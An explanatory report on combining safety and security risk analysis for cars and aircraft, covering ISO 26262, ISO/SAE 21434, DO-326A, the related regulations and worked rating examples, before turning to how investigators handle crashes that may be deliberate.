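In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on an American motorway. The driver was a journalist who had agreed to the experiment. They reached the car through its mobile internet connection and disabled its accelerator. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles, though it knew of no injuries from such an attack. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) cites the case as evidence that a system can be safe only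 if it is also secure.

The attack on the Jeep required no part to fail, because the car's electronics were obeying commands that appeared genuine. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, so a team could have followed it carefully without ever considering such an attack.

New guidance followed quickly. A timeline by the security company NCC Group (2025) lists an SAE guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity in January 2016 and advice from the US road safety regulator that October. Work on ISO/SAE 21434 also began in 2016. The recall probably sped this up, but engineers were already working on the problem. According to *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025), the European project EVITA started in 2009 to develop a way of rating attacks on cars.

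### Rating a fault

The example in this section is an invented anti-theft function. When a car is stolen, the fleet operator sends a "hold" command over the mobile network, and the car keeps its brakes applied until the operator releases them. The ratings below are also invented, but they follow the rules of the two standards.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* contains the procedure for faults, called hazard analysis and risk assessment. The analyst considers each way the function could malfunction, places it in a driving situation, and gives three ratings:

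- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are probably fatal).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically impossible) to E4 (a situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C0 (no difficulty) to C3 (fewer than 90% of people could avoid the harm).

If none of the three ratings is zero, the analyst can add them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals give QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

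| Malfunction | Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes come on while the car is moving | Motorway, with traffic close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Brakes do not release | Stopped on a level crossing as a train approaches | S3 | E1 | C2 | QM |

The second malfunction could also kill, but few drivers stop on a level crossing with a train coming, and most people would have time to get out.

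The engineers have to show that random hardware faults would cause an ASIL D hazard less than about once in 100 million hours of operation. Suppose they add a relay, wired directly to a wheel-speed sensor, that blocks the hold command while the wheels are turning, but add nothing for the level crossing.

### Rating an attack

The procedure for analyzing attacks is threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. It begins with assets, which are things worth protecting, such as the hold command. A damage scenario is the harm to a road user, and a threat scenario is how someone could cause that harm by compromising an asset. An attack path is the series of deliberate actions needed to carry out the threat scenario.

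The analyst rates the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. The safety rating comes from the severity scale of ISO 26262, so S3 counts as severe. The analyst then rates how feasible each attack path is and looks up the risk in a matrix. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

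| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the analyst normally uses the most feasible one. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) adds that each damage scenario gets its own risk value. The simplest way to rate feasibility is by how close the attacker has to get, from "high" for an attack over a network to "very low" for one that needs physical access. This gives the following results for the hold function:

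| Step | Brakes come on while the car is moving | Brakes do not release |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The hold command and the relay | The hold command |
| Damage scenario | Another vehicle hits the car from behind | A train hits the car |
| Threat scenario | Someone forges the command and disables the relay | Someone forges the command |
| Safety impact | Severe | Severe |
| Attack path | Mobile network, then physical work on the relay | Mobile network |
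| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |
| Treatment | Retain the risk and record why | Reduce it, by having the car check who sent the command |

The other possible treatments are to avoid the risk, for example by dropping the function, and to share it with someone else, such as an insurer.

### Why the rankings are reversed

The safety procedure rates the motorway hazard at the top of its scale and the level crossing hazard at the bottom, while the security procedure does the opposite. This is partly because the relay protects against the motorway hazard but not the level crossing one. But the level crossing was left unprotected because of its low exposure rating, which assumes that the fault occurs at a random moment. The TARA matrix omits exposure and controllability, which makes sense when an attacker can track the car's position and choose when to send the command.

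An attacker who cannot follow individual cars could still immobilise a whole fleet at once. Suppose the fleet has 500,000 cars and each spends one minute a year stopped on a level crossing. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so on average about one car is on a crossing at any moment, and the attack would trap it there. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), a British code of practice on security risks to vehicle safety, covers risks of this sort, which look minor for one system but grow when systems depend on each other.

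### How the method changes the rating

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three examples. One uses only the attacker's distance. Another uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws. The third adds up points for the effort an attack would take. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the points and show that the total depends heavily on what attackers already know. Applied to the unprotected hold command, their list gives these scores:

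| Factor | First attacker | Later attacker, using a published method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 26, very low feasibility | 4, high feasibility |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |

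The car is identical in both columns. A carmaker that bases its rating on the first attacker will have to raise the risk from 2 to 5 as soon as someone publishes the method, when the cars are already on the road. It seems safer to rate the later attacker from the start. Breier and Hou propose a similar rule for attacks on hardware, under which a component is not assumed to resist an attack until there is evidence that it does.

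Breier and Hou calculate that the other two methods rate the feasibility of every attack needing physical access as "very low", however weak the component is. The relay would therefore keep its risk value of 2 even if anyone could disable it with a screwdriver. Under the points method, an attack by a proficient attacker with a published method, specialised equipment and little opportunity to reach the car would score 18, which means medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

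This matters most when the impact is major rather than severe, because a physical attack then has a risk value of 1. For such threats, ISO/SAE allows a carmaker to skip the standard's requirements on the security concept, development and validation, although the carmaker must still treat any remaining risk. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components, and in seven of them the attackers used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. Many such mechanisms are physical connections that engineers need during development and repair.

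### What the law requires

Neither standard is law, but UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it, which include the members of the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan but not the United States. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a car security company, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years. Each type of vehicle then needs its own approval, based on a risk assessment, proportionate protection, testing, and the ability to detect and respond to attacks. In the European Union, these requirements have applied to all new cars since July 2024.

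A manufacturer could meet these requirements without ISO/SAE 21434, but few would try. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says the regulation maps closely to the standard. The regulation is stricter in at least one respect, because its annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. Breier and Hou point out that these include debugging ports left over from development. A carmaker therefore cannot ignore such a port just because it scores 1 in the matrix.

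Most of these documents are changing:

- **ISO 26262.** The current edition dates from 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) went out as a draft for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, as did ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026). The German standards body is also tracking a revision of Part 3, the part with the hazard ratings, under a new title, in DIN's *Road vehicles*.
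- **ISO/SAE 21434.** The 2021 edition is still the first. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The scope will stay the same, with more examples of how to carry out a TARA.
- **ISO/SAE PAS 8475.** This companion document, which appeared as a draft in July 2026 as ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), covers cybersecurity assurance levels. These set how thorough the security work should be, much as ASILs do for safety. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, explains that it also introduces a target for how feasible an attack should be once the protection is in place.
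- **UN Regulation 155.** The consolidated text from the UN (2025) includes a third supplement, in force since 10 January 2025. A UN working party, GRVA (2026), has adopted a draft of a fourth, which clarifies the scope, for a vote in March 2027.

The assurance levels could make disagreements between the two rankings easier to see. Under ISO 26262, an ASIL D function needs an assessment by someone from outside the department that developed it, and a QM function needs none. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) sets out a similar scheme for security, whose third level would require an assessor from outside the department. The same brake command could then need an independent security assessment but no safety assessment.

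### Where the two analyses must meet

ISO/SAE 21434 requires carmakers to set up communication channels between security and related disciplines. Its notes name functional safety as one of these, and suggest exchanging hazards and threat scenarios, the goals that each side derives from them, and requirements that conflict. How the teams use the channels is up to them. Four checks would catch most of the gaps in the brake example:

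1. Every hazard that could injure someone appears in the TARA as a damage scenario.
2. Every damage scenario with injuries appears in the hazard analysis. If the security team thought of the level crossing first, the safety team adds it.
3. Every safety measure that the TARA relies on becomes an asset. Otherwise someone may later replace the relay with a cheaper software check, without knowing that the security rating depended on it.
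4. The safety team rates each low-ranked hazard again with an exposure of E4, as if someone had picked the moment. The level crossing then scores 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which would be ASIL C. This is not a valid ASIL, because the levels apply only to malfunctions, but it shows which hazards the security team should look at.

A high ASIL does not guarantee that a processor will resist deliberate attack. Breier and Hou note that researchers have induced harmful faults in processors certified to ASIL D, which run the same program twice and compare the results.

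### Methods that join the two

Researchers have proposed many methods for doing both analyses together. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, divide them into those that start from components and those that start from the whole system. STPA-Sec belongs to the second group. These are four of the best-known others:

| Method | What the analyst starts from | What it tends to miss |
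|---|---|---|
| SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment) | The hazard analysis of ISO 26262, plus a list of six types of attack called STRIDE | Harm from interactions between components that all work |
| FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) | Each component, and how it could fail or be attacked | Attacks on several components at once |
| CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) | The ways people use the system, and how someone could misuse them | Whatever the experts in the room do not think of |
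| Attack-fault trees | One unwanted event, such as a crash | Events that nobody has put at the top of a tree |

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. SAHARA is probably the easiest of the four for a carmaker to adopt, because it extends an analysis the company already does. It could also inherit that analysis's exposure ratings, and so give the level crossing the same low rank.

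An attack-fault tree is an ordinary fault tree in which some of the causes are attacks, each with its own tree of steps below it. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, give the example of a drone that flies into a person. In their fault tree, the drone goes out of control if it miscalculates its path (probability 0.2) or loses messages (0.5). If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. An attacker can also make the drone lose messages by flooding it with traffic, which takes two steps. If each step succeeds half the time (an invented figure), the attack succeeds 25% of the time, and the chance of losing control rises to

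1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 70%

Large trees of this kind are too laborious to draw by hand. Pekaric and colleagues built a toolchain called SAFT-GT that automates much of this work for drones. Safety experts write the fault tree, and the software adds attacks based on the drone's components, the data passing between them, and public databases of known flaws. Another program then calculates the risk of each hazard. The toolchain can repeat this during operation, so a drone can switch to safer behaviour, such as flying home, when its risk rises.

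SAFT-GT's weak point is its probabilities, which it takes from EPSS, a public score that estimates how likely someone is to exploit a given flaw somewhere. Like any fixed attack probability, the score stays the same when the drone's owner blocks one route. Pekaric and colleagues deliberately left out attacker profiles because experts would have to write them by hand and could get them wrong. This is a reasonable choice for an automatic tool, but the tool's results are better for comparing designs than as forecasts. The toolchain also considers only attacks that make the system fail, so it would not report stolen data.

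### What the comparisons found

The published comparisons are mostly small case studies. Torkildson and colleagues carried out one of the clearest, on a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. They had already analysed it with STPA and STPA-Sec, and then added five other ways of looking for threats, one at a time:

| Added method | Extra threats found |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagrams | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse the system) | 2 |
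| Attack trees | 1 |
| Diagrams of the work process | 1 |
| Diagrams of the people involved and their goals | 0 |

They then did the security analysis before the safety analysis and identified four more groups of messages that needed encryption. They concluded that starting with security finds more safety risks, which is plausible, but the same team was analysing the same boat again and would probably have found something new in any order. The new security analysis also used a more detailed diagram, which may explain the result better than the order does. To test the effect of order, different teams would have to analyse the same system with the same diagrams in different orders.

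Yu and colleagues summarise two comparisons of analysis methods for vehicles. The first found that CHASSIS suited the early stages of a design and depended heavily on expert knowledge, while FMVEA suited later stages, when more details were available. The second, on autonomous vehicles, found that STPA-Sec was stronger on organisations and people, while CHASSIS covered an attacker's possible actions more fully. Neither comparison shows which method prevents more harm.

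Marques and colleagues compared their method with the worked example in ISO/SAE 21434, in which an attacker switches off a car's headlamps at night. They took their ratings from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and got a risk value of 3, whereas the standard gives 4. They attribute the difference to how they rated feasibility, but impact seems the likelier cause. CAPEC's rating for this attack is "high", one step below the top, but it is a general severity rating and cannot account for the target being a headlamp on a dark road. With the top rating, their matrix would also have given 4.

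The literature reviews mainly sort methods into types. In 2016, Chockalingam and colleagues searched the literature systematically, found seven integrated methods and compared them on five criteria. They mainly distinguished methods that assess safety and security one after the other from methods that assess them together.

These studies report threat counts, descriptions of the work or expert opinions, such as those Pekaric and colleagues collected in a workshop. None measured what happened to vehicles on the road. Field evidence would be hard to collect, because remote attacks that injure people in cars are so rare that even a useless method would have a good record. The Jeep case is evidence that an attack was possible, but it does not show which method would have found it.

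### When the two aims conflict

Safety and security measures often reinforce each other, as with the relay. Torkildson and colleagues list three other relationships: one can be a condition for the other, they can be independent, or they can conflict.

The usual example of a conflict between safety and security is a brake command that the car has to authenticate before acting on it. A quick check might take five milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 centimetres, a negligible distance. But Yu and colleagues treat a check that takes too long as a hazard in its own right, and one of the causes they list is an attacker who uses up the computer's capacity. If the check then takes half a second, the car travels another 14 metres.

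Engineers can set a deadline for the check, but they still have to decide what the car does when the deadline passes. An attacker who overloads the computer can get a forged command accepted if the car obeys unchecked commands, or stop the car from braking if it ignores them. The best solution is usually to avoid this choice for the most urgent command, for example with a brake pedal that works without any network message.

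The hold function has a conflict of its own. The safety team wants anyone in the car to be able to release the brakes at once, and the security team wants only the operator to be able to, since otherwise a thief could simply drive away. A written record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | An occupant can release the brakes without delay |
| Security requirement | Only the operator can release the brakes |
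| Reasons | Train at a level crossing; theft |
| Decision | An occupant can move the car 30 metres at walking pace, once per hold |
| Remaining risk | A thief can move the car 30 metres; 30 metres may be too short at a wide crossing |
| Test | Release the brakes with the mobile signal blocked and the computer overloaded |
| Approved by | A manager responsible for both safety and security |
| Reopen if | The release mechanism changes, or someone publishes a way around the limit |

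ISO/SAE 21434 gives conflicting requirements as an example of what the disciplines should exchange, but it has no general rule for which requirement takes priority. In this case, a simple rule that safety always takes priority would give thieves a way to release the car. Writing down the reason behind each requirement helps. The safety team needs the car off the crossing, and the security team needs it to stay near where the thief left it, so letting it move 30 metres usually meets both needs.

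## Combining safety and security analysis for aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers, like carmakers, use one procedure for faults and another for attacks. The fault procedure is decades older and sets numerical limits on how often each kind of failure may happen. The attack procedure has no such limits, so manufacturers and regulators had to find another way to decide when an aircraft is secure enough.

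### Probability targets for accidental failure

The standards body SAE International publishes the two main guides to this work. ARP4754 describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 describes the methods of safety assessment. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They list each function, such as showing the crew their position, and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost that function or if it worked wrongly. Each answer is a failure condition, and its effect determines how rare it must be:

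| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

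The strictest limit comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that a new airliner might have 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers divide the requirements among the systems and later use fault trees to check that the finished design meets them.

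Software bugs are not random, so aviation regulators do not ask how probable they are. Instead, the class of the failure condition sets an assurance level, which determines how thoroughly engineers must specify, review and test the software. Regulators had therefore accepted a substitute for probability before they began to address deliberate attacks.

### A separate process for attacks

AFuzion, an aviation training company, quotes safety guidance containing a definition that was "not intended to cover sabotage". Changing the official documents could have taken a decade, so the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, wrote separate documents for security. DO-326A (also called ED-202A) sets out the process, and DO-356A (also called ED-203A) gives methods for carrying it out.

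Both documents deal with "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, this includes malware and forged data but not physical attacks or electromagnetic disturbance.

Military Embedded Systems describes DO-326A as a seven-step process. In outline, the applicant, meaning the company that wants approval for a design, does the following:

1. Agree with the authority on a plan and the evidence it will need.
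2. Define the security scope. No Magic's *Security Scope*, a software company's guide, explains that this means identifying the assets that keep the aircraft airworthy, the points of entry to them, and their surroundings.
3. Assess the risks. A threat condition is the counterpart of a failure condition, an effect on the aircraft or its occupants that an attack could cause. A threat scenario describes how an attacker would bring it about.
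4. Decide whether each risk is acceptable.
5. Develop protection against the risks that are not.
6. Test how effective the protection is.
7. Give the authority the evidence.

In the third step, the security team takes the severity of each threat condition from the functional hazard assessment. It should not also take the probability, because an attacker who can reach two independent computers can make both fail together.

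Requirements go back to the safety team in the fifth step. Any protection the security team adds is a new function that can fail, so it needs its own entry in the functional hazard assessment. The security team may also find a combination of effects that the safety team had not classified because no accident seemed likely to produce it.

### What replaces the failure probability

When engineers prepare new software for a flight computer, they often add a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the software file, so that the computer can reject a damaged copy. The check misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases. If, for illustration, one load in 10,000 is damaged, the computer accepts a damaged file about twice in 100 trillion loads. But an attacker who alters the file can also recalculate the checksum, and the computer will then accept the altered file every time.

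Analysts therefore rate how difficult an attack on an aircraft would be. The European regulator EASA's guidance, *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), defines risk as a combination of the severity of the effect and the "potentiality to attack (or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking)". The more severe the effect, the more difficult the attack has to be. Analysts consider much the same factors as in the points method for cars, such as skill, equipment and opportunity. The guidance also allows engineers to give a protective measure a security assurance level, which works much like the assurance levels for software.

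The American wording keeps more of the old vocabulary. The FAA's proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), would require applicants to analyse vulnerabilities for "the likelihood of exploitation". Little data exists for estimating that likelihood as a frequency. When the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Aviation Cybersecurity* in July 2026, it knew of no reported successful cyberattack on an aircraft's electronics.

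Rating the difficulty of an attack seems more honest than inventing a probability for it, but it leaves analysts without a single figure for the overall risk of a catastrophic event. They can use a fault tree to add up the probabilities of all the ways a failure might destroy the aircraft and compare the total with the limit of one in a billion, but they cannot add "very difficult to attack" to that total.

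### A data gateway, from scope to decision

Suppose an airline wants to fit its airliners with a gateway that would send flight and engine data to the ground through the cabin's internet connection. Mechanics would also use the gateway to load software into the flight control computers and maps into the navigation system.

The assets are the flight control software, the navigation maps and the gateway. The cabin network and all maintenance equipment lie outside the security perimeter. The team assumes that some passengers' devices carry malware and that the airline will occasionally lose a maintenance laptop.

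The guidance leaves the criteria for acceptability to the context. For this example, suppose that the applicant and the authority agree that an attack must be at least moderately difficult if its effect would be major, difficult if it would be hazardous, and very difficult if it would be catastrophic. The assessment might then look like this:

| Threat scenario | Severity | Difficulty at first | Added protection | Difficulty afterwards |
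|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger's device sends altered flight control software through the cabin network | Catastrophic | Moderate: a software filter blocks incoming data | A link that can physically carry data only outwards | Very high |
| Someone loads altered flight control software from a stolen laptop | Catastrophic | Moderate: a password and a locked port | Digital signatures from the manufacturer and the airline | Very high |
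| Malware on a ground server alters a map, which a mechanic loads in good faith | Hazardous | Low: a checksum | A digital signature from the map's supplier | High |
| A passenger overloads the connection, so engine data reaches the ground late | Minor | Low | None | Low |

Only the last risk was acceptable at first. A digital signature is more secure than the checksum because an attacker cannot recalculate it without a secret key. The team asks for two signatures on the flight control software because an attacker could otherwise tamper with it undetected using one stolen key. The airline has to keep its key separate from the manufacturer's, or one intruder could steal both.

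The safety team then examines the new protection. If the flight control computers checked the signatures at every start, a fault in the checking software could stop all of them from restarting after a power interruption in flight, which is a new catastrophic failure condition. The safety team therefore requires the computers to check new software when a mechanic loads it and at each start on the ground, but to restart in flight from the copy they have already checked. The security team accepts that a computer would not detect a later alteration until after landing. The safety team also requires a switch that blocks loading unless the aircraft's weight is on its wheels.

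In the remaining threat scenario, someone inside the manufacturer alters the software before anyone signs it, so both signatures are genuine. No equipment on the aircraft can prevent this, so the decision depends on how the manufacturer controls its own staff and computers.

The applicant might reasonably accept the design if testers playing the attacker fail to get past the one-way link and the signature checks, and if the airline's maintenance instructions specify who holds the keys, how to replace a stolen one, and when to inspect the locks. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence, though it asks for tests from an adversary's perspective only "when necessary". Such tests seem necessary for any catastrophic threat condition.

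### What the regulators require

EASA added security requirements to its certification rules in July 2020, and they took effect in January 2021. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected Areas Recommendations Report*, they cover large and small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. EASA has said it will accept the methods in DO-326A/ED-202A and its companion documents, though an applicant can use another method.

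A second European regulation, Part-IS, applies to organisations. It has covered companies that design or build aircraft since October 2025, and airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026. They must run a management system for information security, assess the risks that could affect aviation safety, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Part-IS addresses the remaining scenario in the gateway example. EASA received 757 comments on the Part-IS proposal, compared with 287 on the rules for aircraft, probably because Part-IS affects many more organisations.

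The United States has no equivalent permanent rule for aircraft design. Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has instead issued special conditions, which are rules for a single design. They generally require the applicant to protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes to them, and set up procedures that keep the protection working. The FAA issued 68 such conditions on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022, and each cost the agency $13,498 on average.

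In August 2024 the FAA proposed to replace most of these special conditions with one standard for airliners and other large aeroplanes, their engines and their propellers. It does not seem to have issued a final rule. By 1 June 2026 it had not sent one to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), and in July GAO still described the rule as a proposal. The delay may have little practical effect, because the FAA intended the rule to carry over the substance of the special conditions.

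### How aircraft differ from cars

In aviation, the applicant bears the burden of proof. According to GAO, FAA engineers review the design of the aircraft's networks, and the applicant must reduce the risks to the FAA's satisfaction before it can get a certificate. Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker must also convince an approval authority, so in Europe the rules for aircraft and cars differ mostly in degree. They differ much more in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator usually acts after a problem appears.

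An update to an aircraft reopens the assessment if it changes the design enough. In June 2026, the FAA issued special conditions for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200, an airliner from the early 1980s, because the modification could connect the aircraft to outside networks. Without such a change, an old design can keep its original approval. It isn't always clear which changes count. RTCA's *WG 72 SC 216 Plenary 18 September 2020 Minutes* (2020) record industry representatives asking EASA whether a change could be significant purely because of its effect on cybersecurity. EUROCAE's *ED-202B* (2024), the successor to ED-202A, has an improved discussion of how to analyse the impact of a change.

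New threats can also reopen the assessment. EASA expects the company that holds the design approval to assess unforeseen threats, and to tell operators and the authority if one is unacceptable. Carmakers have to monitor threats too, and many can send a correction to a whole fleet over the mobile network, but aircraft corrections tend to be slower. In February 2026, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) required locks on certain network interfaces of 1,313 American business jets to prevent unapproved access. The work takes an hour and costs $887 per aircraft. Bombardier had issued instructions for it in July 2022, but Canada's regulator did not order the work until January 2025, and the FAA first ordered it in July 2025. The slower pace does make a faulty update less likely to reach every aircraft at once.

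The oddest boundary in the aircraft process concerns insiders. The process covers a mechanic who loads altered software from a laptop, and the FAA names maintenance laptops as a source of vulnerabilities. It doesn't cover a mechanic who cuts a bundle of wires, because the FAA leaves malicious physical damage to other federal agencies. Yet the two acts could cause the same threat condition, and the Bombardier locks are a physical defence against an electronic attack. An analyst using STPA-Sec would put both mechanics' acts in the same list of loss scenarios.

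This division is defensible if someone else deals with physical attacks such as cutting wires. Airports control who can reach an aircraft, and Part-IS requires organisations to establish the identity and trustworthiness of people with access to sensitive systems. Carmakers have less help, because nobody vets a car's owner or the local garage, and either may have access to the car for years. The UN regulation's list of threats includes staff who abuse their access, but mainly access to the carmaker's servers. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks through physical access, although its simplest method rates the feasibility of all such attacks as very low.

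### Criticisms and the authorities' replies

The rules can be criticised as vague. Applicants must reduce risks "as necessary", and under AMC 20-42 the same major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. The FAA puts the detail outside the rules, in a method of compliance negotiated for each project and in a draft advisory circular published alongside the 2024 proposal. This lets the FAA change the detail as attacks change, but outsiders can't easily check how strict a particular decision was. The FAA acknowledges that repeated special conditions could lead to criteria that differ between projects, which is one of its reasons for wanting a permanent rule.

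The American proposal is also narrower than the European rules because it leaves out helicopters and small aeroplanes. The FAA says its existing regulations are sufficient for these aircraft, and that an advisory group of industry and government experts mainly recommended policy changes for them. EASA took part in the same group but changed its rules for both. The FAA says this was because EASA was following a European requirement that applies to every industry.

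Radio signals are a more serious gap. The definition of unauthorised interaction excludes jamming, and how much navigation spoofing it covers is debatable, although the FAA lists satellite navigation data as a possible source of vulnerabilities. GAO's second report titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks. GAO also warned that text messages between pilots and controllers are poorly authenticated, so an attacker could send a crew a false message cancelling their clearance. A manufacturer cannot fix this alone, because an aircraft can check a signature only if the sender on the ground adds one.

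GAO's report in July was more favourable. It found that the FAA's certification process, together with the proposed rule, matched all the key practices GAO had identified for reducing cybersecurity risk. This shows that the process contains the right steps, but an applicant can follow all of them and still rate an attack as very difficult when it is not. As with cars, the lack of known successful attacks is weak evidence that such ratings are correct.

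## Investigating an accident that may have been deliberate

The security rules for aircraft design deal with electronic interference, so they do not cover a pilot who decides to crash. Investigators have found or suspected that a pilot crashed deliberately in several airline accidents since the 1990s. Safety investigators normally try to explain how well-meaning people and their equipment caused a loss. When the evidence suggests intent, they may have to work alongside the police, who examine the same wreckage for different purposes.

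### What the rules require

The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, maintains the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Other countries with an interest, such as the manufacturer's, can take part and attach their comments to the report. Under Annex 13, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and countries must keep it separate from any proceedings about blame.

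If investigators learn or suspect that someone unlawfully interfered with the flight, they must immediately inform the aviation security authorities. According to ICAO training slides, this applies even if the interference did not cause the accident. The definition of unlawful interference includes destroying an aircraft in service, so it covers pilots who deliberately crash as well as hijackers.

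Countries differ on what happens next. In the United States, the NTSB's investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies, and regulations reproduced by FindLaw give it the first right of access to the wreckage. Under the U.S. Code, however, priority passes to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, notifies the Board that circumstances "reasonably indicate" a possible intentional criminal act. This threshold is low, and the Attorney General decides whether it has been met. The NTSB may still continue its own investigation under another clause of the U.S. Code (2011).

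Congress added this rule in 2000. The year before, the NTSB had considered handing the investigation of the EgyptAir flight 990 crash to the FBI. The FBI led the investigation of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The NTSB gave technical help but published no accident reports on the four aircraft.

Under European Union Regulation 996/2010, the safety and judicial inquiries run in parallel. The safety investigator keeps custody of the flight recorders, and a judicial official may accompany the recorders to the laboratory. The investigator needs the judicial authority's agreement for any test that could damage the evidence, but may generally go ahead if no agreement arrives within two weeks. If a court seizes the evidence, the investigator still has immediate and unlimited access to it. When investigators suspect unlawful interference, they must share what they have found, though witness statements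 and cockpit recordings have some protection.

### Why the two inquiries need different evidence

| | Safety investigation | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another accident | Establish whether someone committed a crime |
| Standard of proof | The most probable explanation | For a conviction, usually guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
| Witnesses | Talk more freely if their statements stay confidential | May have a lawyer, and suspects may stay silent |
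| Cockpit voice recording | Mostly secret, with relevant parts quoted in the report | Evidence that a court may need to hear |
| State of mind | Matters if it shows a gap in medical checks or supervision | Often part of the definition of the crime |

Under the American rules reproduced in Chan Robles' *Title 49*, NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and they are not meant to determine anyone's liability. Nobody represents the dead pilot or cross-examines the experts, so an NTSB finding has not been tested as a criminal court would require.

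Suppose an investigator is 85% confident that a pilot crashed deliberately. That confidence is enough for a finding of probable cause, but most courts would probably not convict on it. A recommendation may need even less certainty. If a cockpit camera would help explain accidents of every kind, investigators can recommend one without deciding what happened on this flight.

In the cases below, the pilots under suspicion died, so no court could try them. The safety report was often the only place where an official body said whether the act was deliberate, even though safety investigations are not designed to judge intent.

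### How investigators infer intent

A flight recorder can show that a switch moved, but not why, so investigators who suspect intent have to infer it. They check whether the recorded movements came from the pilots' controls, and whether a fault or a mistake could have produced the same record. They also look for signs that the person expected the result, such as rehearsing the act, disabling a recorder or resisting a colleague who tried to recover the aircraft.

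Evidence of motive is usually weaker than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of unexplained dives are deliberate, and that 10% of pilots have recently had money or disciplinary problems, compared with 30% of those who crash on purpose. Learning that a pilot had such problems raises the probability of a deliberate act from 5% to only about 14%. A rehearsal on an earlier flight might be 500 times as common before a deliberate crash as before an accidental one, and evidence of a rehearsal alone would raise the probability from 5% to 96%.

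### EgyptAir 990 and SilkAir 185

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999 with 217 people on board. Egypt was entitled to lead the investigation because the crash was in international waters, but it delegated the work to the NTSB.

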